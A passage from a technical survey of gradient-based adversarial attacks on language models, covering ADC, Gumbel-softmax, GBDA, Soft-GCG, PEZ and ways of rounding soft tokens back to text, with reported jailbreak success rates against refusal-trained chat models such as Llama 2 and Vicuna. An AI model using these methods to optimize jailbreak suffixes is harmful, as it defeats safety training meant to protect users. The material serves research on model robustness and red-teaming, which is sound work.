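Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization (ADC) directly limits the number of tokens in a mixture. Hu, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (May 2024). They found that optimizing over the whole simplex usually gave dense mixtures, and that replacing these with their heaviest tokens made the loss rise sharply. ADC therefore reduces the number of tokens in the mixture during the search, at a pace that depends on how well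 the search is doing.

After each gradient step, ADC counts how many tokens of the wanted reply the model would still get wrong when it reads the current soft text. With E errors, each position may keep about

S = e^E tokens.

S is almost 3,000 tokens per position with eight errors, about 20 with three, and 2.7 with one. With no errors, S is 1 and every position becomes a single token. The method keeps the S largest weights, sets the others to 0 and rescales the row. For example, with S = 2, (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0). If removing tokens brings back errors, S rises again, which loosens the constraint.

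When S isn't a whole number, positions get different limits. Hu and colleagues give the example of S = 1.2 with 20 positions, where four random positions keep two tokens and the other 16 keep one. This spreads the last part of the transition over several positions. The formula above can't produce 1.2, because the number of errors is a whole number. The example fits a different rule from the same passage, the exponential of the loss.

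To test the adaptive rule, they compared it with fixed limits on 520 requests. The table gives the share for which the final text succeeded:

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

This is the most direct evidence from the three methods that the path to the corners matters. Keeping one token throughout removes the benefit of the relaxation, and always keeping three on Llama 2 never produced a working text. ADC also depends on momentum, which adds most of the optimizer's previous step to the next one. Without it, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

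On the same requests, GCG succeeded on 53.8% with Llama 2, using a slightly larger maximum computation. ADC was less impressive on a stricter test of optimization, in which the model had to produce an exact string. It succeeded on 32.6% of 574 strings with Llama 2, compared with 41.3% for GCG, though it did better than GCG on two other models. Hu and colleagues observed that ADC slows once the loss is low. A combined method that runs ADC from half as many starting points and, if that fails, switches to GCG for 100 steps reached 75.4% on Llama 2 with two thirds of GCG's maximum computation. The relaxed search seems good at finding a promising region, and exact token swaps at completing the search from there. When *Claudini* later gave PGD, ADC and GCG equal computation on a harmless task, their average losses were nearly the same.

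### Why softmax scores can stall

Applying softmax to scores, as ASCC does for its short word lists, also keeps the weights on the simplex. Hu and colleagues avoid softmax because the derivative with respect to a token's score is proportional to that token's weight, so a token with almost no weight can hardly regain it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari had the same problem after giving each original token a score of 20 and every other token a score of 0. The original token then had 99.994% of the weight, each alternative had about two billionths, and changes in the scores had almost no effect on the weights.

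A small token weight slows multiplicative updates much less than it slows plain gradient steps on softmax scores. Suppose a token has a weight of one in a million, its derivative is better than the leading token's by 1, and the step size is 0.1. Its weight catches up with the leading token's in about 140 multiplicative updates, but plain gradient steps on softmax scores take about five million. Euclidean projection and ADC can bring a token back from a weight of 0 in one step if its derivative is large enough.

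A good optimizer can apparently overcome most of the problem. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (July 2025) used softmax weights for a harmless task with a known answer. They gave a model a hidden sequence of random tokens, recorded its probabilities for the next token, and searched for the input that reproduced them. The hidden sequence always has a loss of 0, so any failure means the search missed a solution that exists. Their method, SODA, uses a version of Adam, which scales each score's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a tiny derivative doesn't have to mean a tiny step. SODA also shrinks all scores towards 0 at every step, which keeps any token's score from rising too far above the others, and it periodically clears the optimizer's memory or restarts from random scores.

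On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of 10,000 sequences of one to ten tokens, compared with 11.8% for GCG with a similar maximum running time. SODA recovered all sequences of up to three tokens, 86.7% of those with seven and 13.6% of those with ten. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, its recovery rate fell to 42.4% at five tokens and 2.9% at seven.

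Skapars and colleagues also tested how much of this success came from the relaxation. The recovery rate fell to 20.0% without shrinking the scores and to 44.2% without the periodic resets. With softmax weights but none of the optimizer changes, it was 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% they got by moving the embeddings freely, without the simplex.

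## Sampling soft tokens with the Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-softmax method is a compromise between the expected loss over random texts and the loss at the average embedding. It gives the model random soft tokens, and a temperature parameter controls how close they are to actual tokens.

### Drawing a token by adding noise

The Gumbel-softmax builds on the Gumbel-max trick, an exact way to draw a token with given probabilities. A program adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum. To generate each noise value, it draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u).

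Suppose the tokens of the running example have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the noise comes out as 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1:

| Token | Log-probability | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| p | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.19 |
| q | −1.20 | −0.1 | −1.30 |

This draw selects p. With fresh noise each time, o wins 20% of draws, p 50% and q 30%.

Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, use a poster session to explain why this works. On average, eight students and two professors arrive per hour, at independent random times, so the first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/10. The waiting time for an event with rate r is X/r, where X is a random waiting time for rate 1. The negative logarithm of X/r is log r − log X, and −log X has the Gumbel distribution. Picking the highest sum of log-rate and Gumbel noise therefore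 means picking the earliest arrival, so each token is picked with a probability proportional to its rate. Adding the same constant to every log-probability doesn't change which token is picked, so a search can use unrestricted scores instead of probabilities.

The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the scores being optimized. Once the noise is fixed, the selected token depends only on the scores. But a tiny change in a score almost never changes which token is selected, so the derivative of the selection with respect to the scores is zero except at ties, where it doesn't exist.

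### From the maximum to a softmax

In 2016, two groups independently solved this by replacing the choice of the highest sum with a softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave the method its usual name, while Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, named it after "continuous" and "discrete". With temperature τ, the weights are

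```
weight of token i  =  exp((log-probability of i + noise of i) / τ)  /  (sum of these terms over all tokens)
```

At temperature 1, the draw in the table gives the soft token (0.18, 0.62, 0.20), which has a loss of 0.49. At temperature 0.1, the same draw puts 99.998% of the weight on p, and the loss is almost exactly −1, the loss of p itself.

To attack a text, the program draws noise for every vocabulary token at every position, averages the token embeddings using the resulting weights, and runs the model forward and backward. The weights depend smoothly on the scores, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Averaged over many draws, this gradient equals the gradient of the expected loss over soft tokens, but it is a biased estimate of the gradient for actual tokens.

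### Bias and variance

We can calculate this bias for a choice between only o and p, where p has a probability of 10%. The expected loss over actual tokens is −0.1, and its derivative with respect to p's score is −0.09. A search for the highest loss should therefore lower p's score. The Gumbel-softmax gradient depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one draw |
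|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | 2.0 |

At temperature 1, the average gradient has the wrong sign because many draws are mixtures, and a mixture with a little of p has a higher loss than o alone. Gradient ascent would raise p's probability to about 15% and stop there. At temperature 0.01, the average gradient is nearly correct, but individual draws are so noisy that it would take more than 500 of them to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

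The variance is high because most draws contribute no gradient, while the rare draw that is nearly a tie contributes a very large one. In the three-token draw above, the winner leads the runner-up by 1.11. At temperature 0.01, the runner-up's weight is about e⁻¹¹¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero. *GSQ* (2026), which uses these samples to choose low-precision weights for language models, shows that the softmax derivatives shrink exponentially with the lead divided by the temperature. It recommends the optimizer Lion, which works better with tiny values because it uses only the sign of its averaged gradient.

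Theory gives little practical guidance on the temperature. Maddison and colleagues proved that with n tokens and a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1), the distribution of soft tokens has no peak inside the simplex. That limit is 0.5 for three tokens but about eight millionths for the Llama 3 vocabulary, and at a temperature that low, gradients would almost always vanish. In the applications that Huijben and colleagues surveyed, most people either fixed the temperature between 0.1 and 1 or gradually lowered it, starting between 1 and 5 and ending between 0.1 and 0.5.

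It isn't clear how much the temperature schedule matters. Jang and colleagues found that various schedules worked well, and Maddison and colleagues did not find lowering the temperature important. But in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), where a network learns to write programs in discrete symbols, fast cooling hurt accuracy. Accuracy was 0% when the temperatures reached their final value after 1,000 steps, 41% after 5,000 and 100% after 10,000 or more. All runs lasted 100,000 steps, so the networks that cooled quickly did not recover even with at least 95,000 more steps of training.

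### Sharp samples from a blurred distribution

A low temperature makes each sample sharp without changing the underlying probabilities. Dividing every token's sum of log-probability and Gumbel noise by the same temperature doesn't change which sum is highest, so the token with the largest weight is the one the Gumbel-max trick would pick. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at every temperature, each token has the largest weight with its original probability. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.01 gives an almost pure token nearly every time, but half the time it isn't the token with probability 0.5.

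Uncertainty at each position compounds over a text. If the most likely token has a probability of 50% at each of 20 positions, a random draw contains all 20 of those tokens about once in a million draws. Geisler and colleagues warn that the Gumbel-softmax on its own neither enforces nor encourages a distribution concentrated on few tokens. The loss can still favour such a distribution, since the expected loss over actual tokens always has a maximum at a single text. But if two tokens are equally good at some position, nothing pushes the search towards one over the other.

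Training at a high temperature can sometimes sharpen the distribution more than training at a low one. Huijben and colleagues describe an argument for this from text generation, where a second network is trained to distinguish generated text from real text. At a high temperature, the generator can produce nearly discrete tokens only if its scores are far apart, so training pushes them apart. The argument depends on the loss penalizing mixtures, but an attack's loss rewards a mixture that works better than any single token.

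The temperature has this effect only because of the noise. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), which chooses the tokens that represent an image, uses a softmax without noise. In that setup, a fixed temperature cannot change the best achievable value, because doubling all the scores cancels a doubled temperature. The temperature only rescales the gradients, although changing it during the search can still affect the result. With noise, doubling the scores doesn't change the noise, so it no longer cancels a doubled temperature.

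### Straight-through and score-function gradients

The straight-through version, also from Jang and colleagues, gives the model the winning token itself, so every loss is computed on an actual text. The soft weights are used only to compute the gradient. The gradient is still unreliable, because it uses the slope at the winning token to predict the effect of switching to another. In the choice between o and p, the average straight-through gradient at temperature 1 is +0.10, even further from the correct −0.09 than the ordinary version's +0.02. Most draws select o, where the slope wrongly points towards p, as it did in the first-order score.

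Score-function gradients, also known as REINFORCE, avoid this error because they don't differentiate the model at all. The program draws an actual text and computes

```
Loss(text)  ×  gradient of log P(text) with respect to the scores
```

The average of this product equals the gradient of the expected loss. In the example, drawing o contributes 0 because its loss is 0. Drawing p contributes −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 and happens 10% of the time, so the average is −0.09, as required.

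The standard deviation of one draw is 0.27, lower than for the Gumbel-softmax at temperature 0.1. But it is this low only because the losses are close to zero. Adding 10 to both losses would leave the correct gradient unchanged and raise the standard deviation to 2.7. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline from the loss, such as the average loss of other samples.

A baseline doesn't remove the variance that comes from judging a whole text by one number. If a draw has a high loss, the method raises the scores of all 20 of its tokens, even if only one of them helped. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A Gumbel-softmax draw instead gives a separate, though biased, derivative for every token at every position.

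Their experiments favour the biased method. In one, a network with 20 random variables of ten values each was trained to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Its final loss was 73.1 with score-function gradients, 59.7 with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 with the ordinary version. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with VIMCO, a stronger score-function method that uses the other samples as a baseline. For modelling whole images, VIMCO generally did better with linear networks and the relaxation with nonlinear ones. All these variables had far fewer values than a vocabulary has tokens, so the results may not carry over to text attacks.

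### Training a network to propose changes

In 2018, the Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues used the method to train two networks that attack a text classifier. The first chooses which k words to change. It draws k soft choices of position, takes the largest of the k weights at each position, and blends the word there with a blank in that proportion. The second network chooses replacements from the 500 most frequent words. During training, the classifier receives weighted averages of these words' embeddings. After training, the two networks pick their top-ranked positions and words without search or further calls to the classifier.

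The Gumbel-softmax attack was the fastest one tested, even with training time included, but it was weaker than the greedy attack. Changing two words in film reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 75 for the greedy attack. The variance also made training harder. With only 25,000 reviews to learn from, the second network first had to train on greedy scores for 1,000 of them.

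Networks that propose attacks in one pass would suit the inner maximization of adversarial training, but they would need updating as the classifier changes.

### GBDA

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) optimized a separate distribution for each text. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) keeps a matrix of scores with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. The original token at each position starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts at 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 76%, so an initial sample of a 20-token text has nearly five random changes on average. A score of 15 raises the probability to 98.5%, and most initial samples have no changes.

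Each of the 100 steps draws ten soft texts and adjusts the scores to lower the sum of three terms:

- **A margin loss**, which is positive until some wrong class leads the correct one by a chosen amount, and zero after that. It gives the attack no reason to continue once the classifier is clearly wrong.
- **A fluency penalty**, the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model. For a soft token, it averages the values of the individual tokens by weight.
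- **A similarity penalty** based on BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar one in the new text.

The language model must have the same vocabulary as the classifier, so Guo and colleagues had to train a new language model to attack BERT. The attack turned "The European Commission" into "Thecom Commission" without the fluency penalty and into "The eurozone Union" with it. A large enough gain in one of the three terms of the objective can offset a loss in another. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", which reverses the meaning despite the similarity penalty.

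After the optimization, GBDA draws actual texts from the distribution until the classifier misclassifies one, up to 100 draws. Checking actual texts makes each success a valid lower bound for the texts that the rule allows. The attack can also succeed even if most of the distribution's texts fail. If only 5% of them fooled the classifier, 100 draws would include a success 99.4% of the time.

On news articles, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack, a leading attack at the time that doesn't use gradients. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text. Guo and colleagues also optimized the distribution on GPT-2 and tried its samples on BERT. This lowered BERT's accuracy on the same task to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack. GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

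Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) adapted the approach to misspellings in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. They split a word into several tokens and searched for replacements for the middle ones. An attack that worked with soft tokens could fail with the most likely actual tokens, so they added a second loss computed on those actual tokens. Their printed formula draws noise from a uniform distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. With uniform noise, the sampled tokens would no longer follow the softmax probabilities.

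GBDA did much worse on language models trained to refuse requests. On Vicuna, its success rate was less than half that of GCG or PGD. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations of GBDA and another 128 of a version that lowers the temperature. Slow steps don't explain the gap either, since GBDA ran about 29 steps per second, slightly more than PGD and far more than GCG's 0.3. In 60 seconds, GCG did better with about 18 steps than GBDA did with more than 1,700.

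### Soft-GCG

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, July 2026) reported much better results with essentially the same relaxation. Its method, Soft-GCG, gives each suffix position one score per token and draws soft tokens with Gumbel noise. It minimizes either the negative log probability of the wanted reply, as GCG does, or a margin loss in which the first token of the reply counts five times as much as the others. It has no fluency or similarity penalty.

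The main addition is a cooling schedule. One version lowers the temperature steadily from 2 to 0.1. The other has three phases:

| Part of the run | Temperature | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 2.5 to 1 | Explore many mixtures |
| Third quarter | 1 to 0.5 | Settle on a structure while changes are still possible |
| Last quarter | 0.5 to 0.01 | Force the soft tokens towards actual ones |

At the end, Soft-GCG takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Cakar and colleagues expected to need GCG steps afterward to repair the damage from this rounding. But when they split a fixed number of steps between Soft-GCG and GCG, runs with more Soft-GCG steps did better, and Soft-GCG alone matched GCG.

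They credit the cooling with closing the gap between soft and actual tokens. Cooling can only be part of the explanation, because it sharpens the samples but not the scores. If the scores still make several tokens likely at many positions, the final text may be one that the model almost never received during the search. Presumably the scores fairly clearly favored one token at most positions by the end, but the success rates alone don't show this.

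A run took about 2.5 minutes instead of 81 on the same hardware, a 33-fold speedup. The comparison used 20-token suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (2023). In shorter runs of 500 steps, the speedup was about 43-fold.

These figures mostly reflect how much computation each step takes. Soft-GCG computes one gradient per step, while GCG also evaluates a batch of candidates, 128 in the shorter runs. If a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, a GCG step takes the equivalent of about 131 forward passes and a Soft-GCG step takes 3, a ratio of about 44. The comparison gives both methods the same number of steps rather than the same amount of time. Per step, GBDA was also about 100 times as fast as GCG on Vicuna, but it did worse when both had the same amount of time. A better test would stop GCG after 2.5 minutes, or measure how long each method takes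 to reach the same loss.

The evidence that Soft-GCG also finds better suffixes comes from very few searches. Because GCG is so slow, Cakar and colleagues produced only one suffix per configuration in the long runs. They tested each suffix many times on a large set of requests, which measures that suffix's success rate precisely but doesn't show how much another run of the same method would differ. Cardoso and colleagues found that this difference can be large when they repeated GCG from an identical starting text.

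The measure of success was also lenient, since it counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase. In a separate experiment from the same paper, the success rate by this measure was 39% with no suffix. With a GCG suffix it was 76%, but two automatic judges that checked for harmful content both put it at 0%. Soft-GCG's apparent success rate fell from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 34% on the 4-billion version and 0% on the 12-billion one. Cakar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of safety training. Vocabulary size can't explain the decline across the Gemma 3 models, because they all share the same vocabulary.

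## Turning soft solutions back into tokens

An attacker can send only text, so a search over soft tokens has to end by replacing each one with an actual token, which is called rounding. Rounding can undo everything the search gained. Soft-GCG rounded once, at the end of a run, while PGD rounded after every step.

### Rounding rules and rounding loss

Rounding by largest weight picks the token with the highest weight in the mixture. Rounding by nearest embedding picks the token whose embedding lies closest to the soft token, and it also works for free embedding vectors, which have no weights. Rounding by sampling draws a token at each position, using the weights as probabilities, so a program can draw many texts and keep the best.

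In the running example, the soft optimum lies at (0.93, 1.07) and mixes 46% p with 54% q. Choosing the token with the largest weight returns q. Choosing the nearest embedding also returns q, at a distance of 1.31, compared with 1.42 for o and 1.52 for p. The loss for q is −0.5, which is worse than the loss for the unchanged text. Sampling returns p or q but never o, so extra draws don't help.

The two deterministic rules can disagree. A mixture of 30% o, 36% p and 34% q has the average embedding (0.72, 0.68). Choosing the token with the largest weight gives p, which has the lowest loss of the three, while choosing the token with the nearest embedding gives o, which has the highest. Some papers define the nearest token as the one with the highest dot product. That definition would give p here, because longer embeddings tend to have higher dot products.

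Rounding loss is the value of the soft solution minus the value of the rounded text. In the example it is 1.01 − (−0.5) = 1.51. The relaxation gap accounts for 1.01 of this, which no rounding rule could avoid because the best actual token has a value of 0. The other 0.5 comes from choosing q instead of o. For a real model we usually can't make this split, because we don't know the best text. A large rounding loss may therefore mean that the rule chose badly or that no good text exists.

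### What free vectors can reach

A soft token in the simplex stays inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's embeddings, but a free embedding vector can lie anywhere in embedding space. In the running example, the loss at (10, 10) is 32.5, and it keeps growing farther out in that direction.

Each input position in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes one of 128,256 tokens, which is about 17 bits of information. A free vector at the same position has 8,192 coordinates, and even at only 16 bits each, these make 131,072 bits, or about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁷ possible patterns. Most of these patterns are presumably useless, but a trained vector can still hold far more than one token. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained input vectors from which a language model could reproduce long texts. One vector was enough for 1,568 tokens, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens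 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

Actual tokens are a special case of free vectors, so the best free vectors are at least as good as the best tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) therefore treats the result of tuning free embeddings as an upper bound on what any text prompt could achieve. The bound holds only if the tuning finds the best vectors.

The number of possible text prompts also limits what they can do. For a given model and query, each prompt can give at most one 21-token reply a probability above one half. There are about 128,000 times as many 21-token replies as prompts of up to 20 tokens, so for at least 99.999% of the replies, no such prompt can do this, whatever the model's weights. Nearly all of these unreachable replies are gibberish, and an attacker may not want any of them. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for prompts much shorter than the answer.

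Their main result on expressive limits concerns one prompt that must work for several queries. For some sets of queries, no transformer with fixed weights can reach a given low loss for every possible choice of answers, even if the prompt's length grows as a fixed power of the answers' length. The proof constructs two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt grows. Attention is a weighted average, and with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, there is a limit to how many times more attention one token can get than another. If that limit is 50, a 10-token query after a 9,990-token prompt gets at most about 5% of the attention.

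The same dilution also occurs when the answer is much longer than the prompt, because the prompt's average effect on each answer token fades. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems in suitably built transformers. If the answers have a maximum length, a transformer built for the given queries can produce any of those answers with a suitable prompt, provided no query is the beginning of another. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out producing a short target, such as a sentence about lemon cake.

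Yu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset. Discreteness may not fully explain the difference, because the dilution argument seems to need only embeddings of bounded norm, and soft prompt vectors can have any norm. Soft prompts also have limits. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) finds that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a soft prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that share a token and shows that no soft prompt can make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights memorize both.

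*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Yu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own theorem, because that transformer is a special construction. But their theorem covers every transformer that fits their definition, so the construction must fall outside it in some way, perhaps in how its attention works or in what counts as an answer.

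### Close to a text but unlike it

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found that a soft prompt very close to a real text need not behave like that text. They trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 Large classify texts, with a penalty on the squared distance between the prompt and the embeddings of an unrelated text chosen in advance. They used five classification tasks and 62 such texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences.

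On four of the tasks, the rounded prompts shared on average at least 94% of their words with the unrelated text, and the soft prompts were at most 2% less accurate than prompts trained without the penalty. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the drop in accuracy was 2.3%. One soft prompt rounded exactly to a line of C++ code, but the model used it to rate film reviews on a five-point scale about as accurately as with an unconstrained prompt. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest and 0.2% for the largest, so the mismatch between a soft prompt and its nearest text may be worse in today's much larger models.

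This happens because infinitely many points round to each token, and a deep network can respond very differently to points that round to the same one. An extreme case in the running example is the point (1, 1), which is equally far from o, p and q and has a loss of 1. A very small move from there can give a soft token that rounds to any of the three, still with a loss of almost 1, but the losses of o, p and q themselves are 0, −1 and −0.5.

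### Rounding a single trained vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, measured the effect of rounding on one free vector. They placed the vector before mathematics problems and trained it to make an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model likely to write a word such as "Wait" after each sentence instead of concluding. Training brought the loss down, meaning that the vector worked, but replacing the vector with the nearest token's embedding typically returned the loss to its level before training.

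To find out why, they trained two such vectors, e₁ and e₂, from different random seeds and tested points on the line between them:

```
e(α)  =  (1 − α) e₁ + α e₂      for α between 0 and 1
```

Without rounding, the loss was low near both ends of the line, so small changes to the vectors kept it low. When Zhang and colleagues rounded each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. They conclude that rounding moves a vector too far for the loss to stay low.

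The line test adds less than it seems to, because many points on the line probably round to the same few tokens. It also can't distinguish bad rounding from a large relaxation gap. If there is only one position to fill, a program could evaluate every token in the vocabulary to find out whether any works.

Zhang and colleagues then added random noise during training to make the vector more tolerant of changes. Training still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times that of the numbers in the model's embedding table, but the vector still failed when rounded to the nearest token. A likely reason is that rounding is not random. Noise of this size moves a 4,096-dimensional vector by about 12.8 units in total but only by about 0.2 along any particular direction, while rounding may move it much further along a direction that matters.

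Rounding the vector every 300 steps and then resuming training also failed. The loss jumped at each rounding and fell afterwards, but the jumps didn't get smaller. Neither using other measures of distance nor training ten vectors instead of one fixed this.

### PEZ and its continuous copy

Rounding after every step cancels small steps, as in the first section. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt that they never overwrite with tokens during the search. Their method, PEZ, works as follows:

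1. Start the continuous copy at the embeddings of random tokens.
2. Find the nearest actual token to the copy at each position.
3. Compute the gradient at the embeddings of those tokens.
4. Apply the gradient step to the continuous copy, and return to step 2.
5. After the last step, return the nearest tokens.

Small steps now add up until the copy is closer to another token. The model also receives only actual tokens, so no gradient is computed at a point between them.

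PEZ can still go wrong in the same way as the relaxed search. In the running example, if the search starts from o and takes steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the copy moves towards p and crosses the midpoint after about ten steps. The gradient at p pushes it back, but also towards larger values of y, and after about 40 steps q becomes the nearest token. From then on the search alternates between p and q and never returns to o. In the long run it spends 46% of its steps at p and 54% at q. These are exactly the weights of the soft optimum, because the loss is quadratic and so the average of the gradients at p and q equals the gradient at the average of their embeddings. PEZ as printed would return p or q, while a version that stored the best text visited would return o.

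Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on harmless classification tasks. For film reviews, they optimized ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large and then tried the best ones on OPT, a larger model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Accuracy on GPT-2 Large | Accuracy on OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Rounding at every step, no continuous copy | 87.6% | 65.3% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 72.4% |
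| Soft prompt | 93.4% | cannot transfer |

On the model it was optimized for, PEZ was no better than rounding at every step, given the standard errors. It did better on OPT, which suggests that the continuous copy helped find prompts that depend less on one model. The soft prompt's lead of about five points comes from both the relaxation gap and PEZ's failure to find the best tokens.

A soft prompt may also lose its advantage outside the setting in which it was optimized. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that describe an image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They then gave the prompts to an image generator with the same text encoder. On one collection, images generated from eight PEZ tokens had a similarity of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.41 for eight soft tokens.

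PEZ did badly on a harder optimization task. *Claudini* tested how well different methods could find 15-token suffixes that made five models produce random ten-token strings, giving each method the same amount of computation. PEZ had an average loss of 11.2, compared with 4.4 for GCG. Random strings are an unusual target, and the methods used default settings, but the task measures the search itself because it needs no judge of harmful content.

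### Penalizing distance from real embeddings

Regularized relaxation lets the vectors move freely but adds a penalty to keep them near the vocabulary. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, minimize

```
Loss  +  (λ/2) × (sum over positions of the squared distance to the average token embedding)
```

and then round each vector to the nearest embedding. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice they use weight decay, which shrinks the vectors towards zero at every step, because the average embedding lies close to zero.

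The penalty pulls towards the average of the vocabulary's embeddings rather than towards any actual token. In the running example, we maximize the loss minus the penalty, and the average embedding is (0.67, 0.67). With λ = 2, the best point is (0.96, 1.02), which still rounds to q. With λ = 3, it is (0.86, 0.87), which rounds to o. This is the right answer, but only because o is the token nearest to the average. A strong enough penalty would lead to o even if o had the lowest loss of the three tokens.

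Jacob Chacko and colleagues compared their method with an earlier embedding attack that has no penalty, rounding the outputs of both to tokens in the same way. On 200 requests that Llama 2 should refuse, the rounded texts succeeded 31.5% of the time with their method and 5% with the earlier one. On Vicuna, the success rates were 48% and 14%.

Their ablation shows that the penalty explains only part of this. Without weight decay, the method still succeeded on 26.5% of requests with Llama 2 and 17.5% with Vicuna. With a weight decay of 0.1, it succeeded on 34.5% and 36%. On Llama 2, most of the advantage over the earlier attack therefore came from other changes, including limiting the size of the gradient and adjusting the step size during the run. On Vicuna, the penalty made the larger difference.

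On *Claudini*'s random strings, regularized relaxation had an average loss of 16.5, worse than the 15.7 of a method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. Poor tuning may partly explain this, since Jacob Chacko and colleagues chose a different step size for each model.

A penalty that pulls each vector towards its nearest token would suit the purpose better, but the results of Khashabi and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't be reliable either. Rounding a vector to a token increases the loss by at most the distance between them times the steepest slope of the loss on the path between them. The penalty reduces the distance, but the search can still reach points where the slope is very steep. A penalty strong enough to hold the vectors exactly at tokens also stops them from moving between tokens, much as the entropy and sparsity limits described earlier do.

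### Finishing with discrete search

The remaining option is to round anyway and then repair the damage with exact token swaps. In the running example, the search rounds to q, evaluates the other two tokens and returns o. As long as the program stores the best text so far, these swaps cannot make the result worse. They can reduce the part of the rounding loss that comes from a bad choice of tokens, but not the relaxation gap.

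The best evidence for finishing with a discrete search comes from Hu and colleagues' exact-string test on Llama 2, where ADC followed by GCG succeeded on 75.4% of strings, far more than either method alone. If the two methods succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on only about 60% of strings, and probably on fewer in practice, because the same strings tend to be hard for both. The relaxed search therefore seems to have given GCG better starting points.

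Cakar and colleagues found no such benefit when they added GCG steps after Soft-GCG. They may have missed an improvement because their measure of success was lenient, or rounding may have done little harm after the cooling, leaving GCG little to fix. In *Claudini*, where AI agents designed new search methods, the best methods built on ADC and reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned version of GCG. The mixtures in these ADC-based methods become sparse during the search, so a final rounding step changes them less.

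Finishing with a discrete search brings in that search's weaknesses. In the earlier example of two changes that only work together, if rounding returns the original text, any one swap lowers the loss, so a greedy search stops at 0. If rounding gets just one of the two changes right, the search starts lower, at −1, but reaches 3 with one more swap. The loss of the rounded text is thus a poor measure of how good a starting point it is.

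## Token sequences that change when the text is re-encoded

Rounding produces a sequence of actual tokens, but most services accept only text. The service runs its own tokenizer on that text, and the result can differ from the sequence the search found. When it does, the search has measured the loss of an input the model never receives.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most large language models use byte-pair encoding, in which a tokenizer builds tokens from a list of merges. To make the list, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters or bytes and applies the merges in order.

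Take an invented tokenizer with the characters a, b and c and three merges:

1. a + b → ab
2. b + c → bc
3. ab + c → abc

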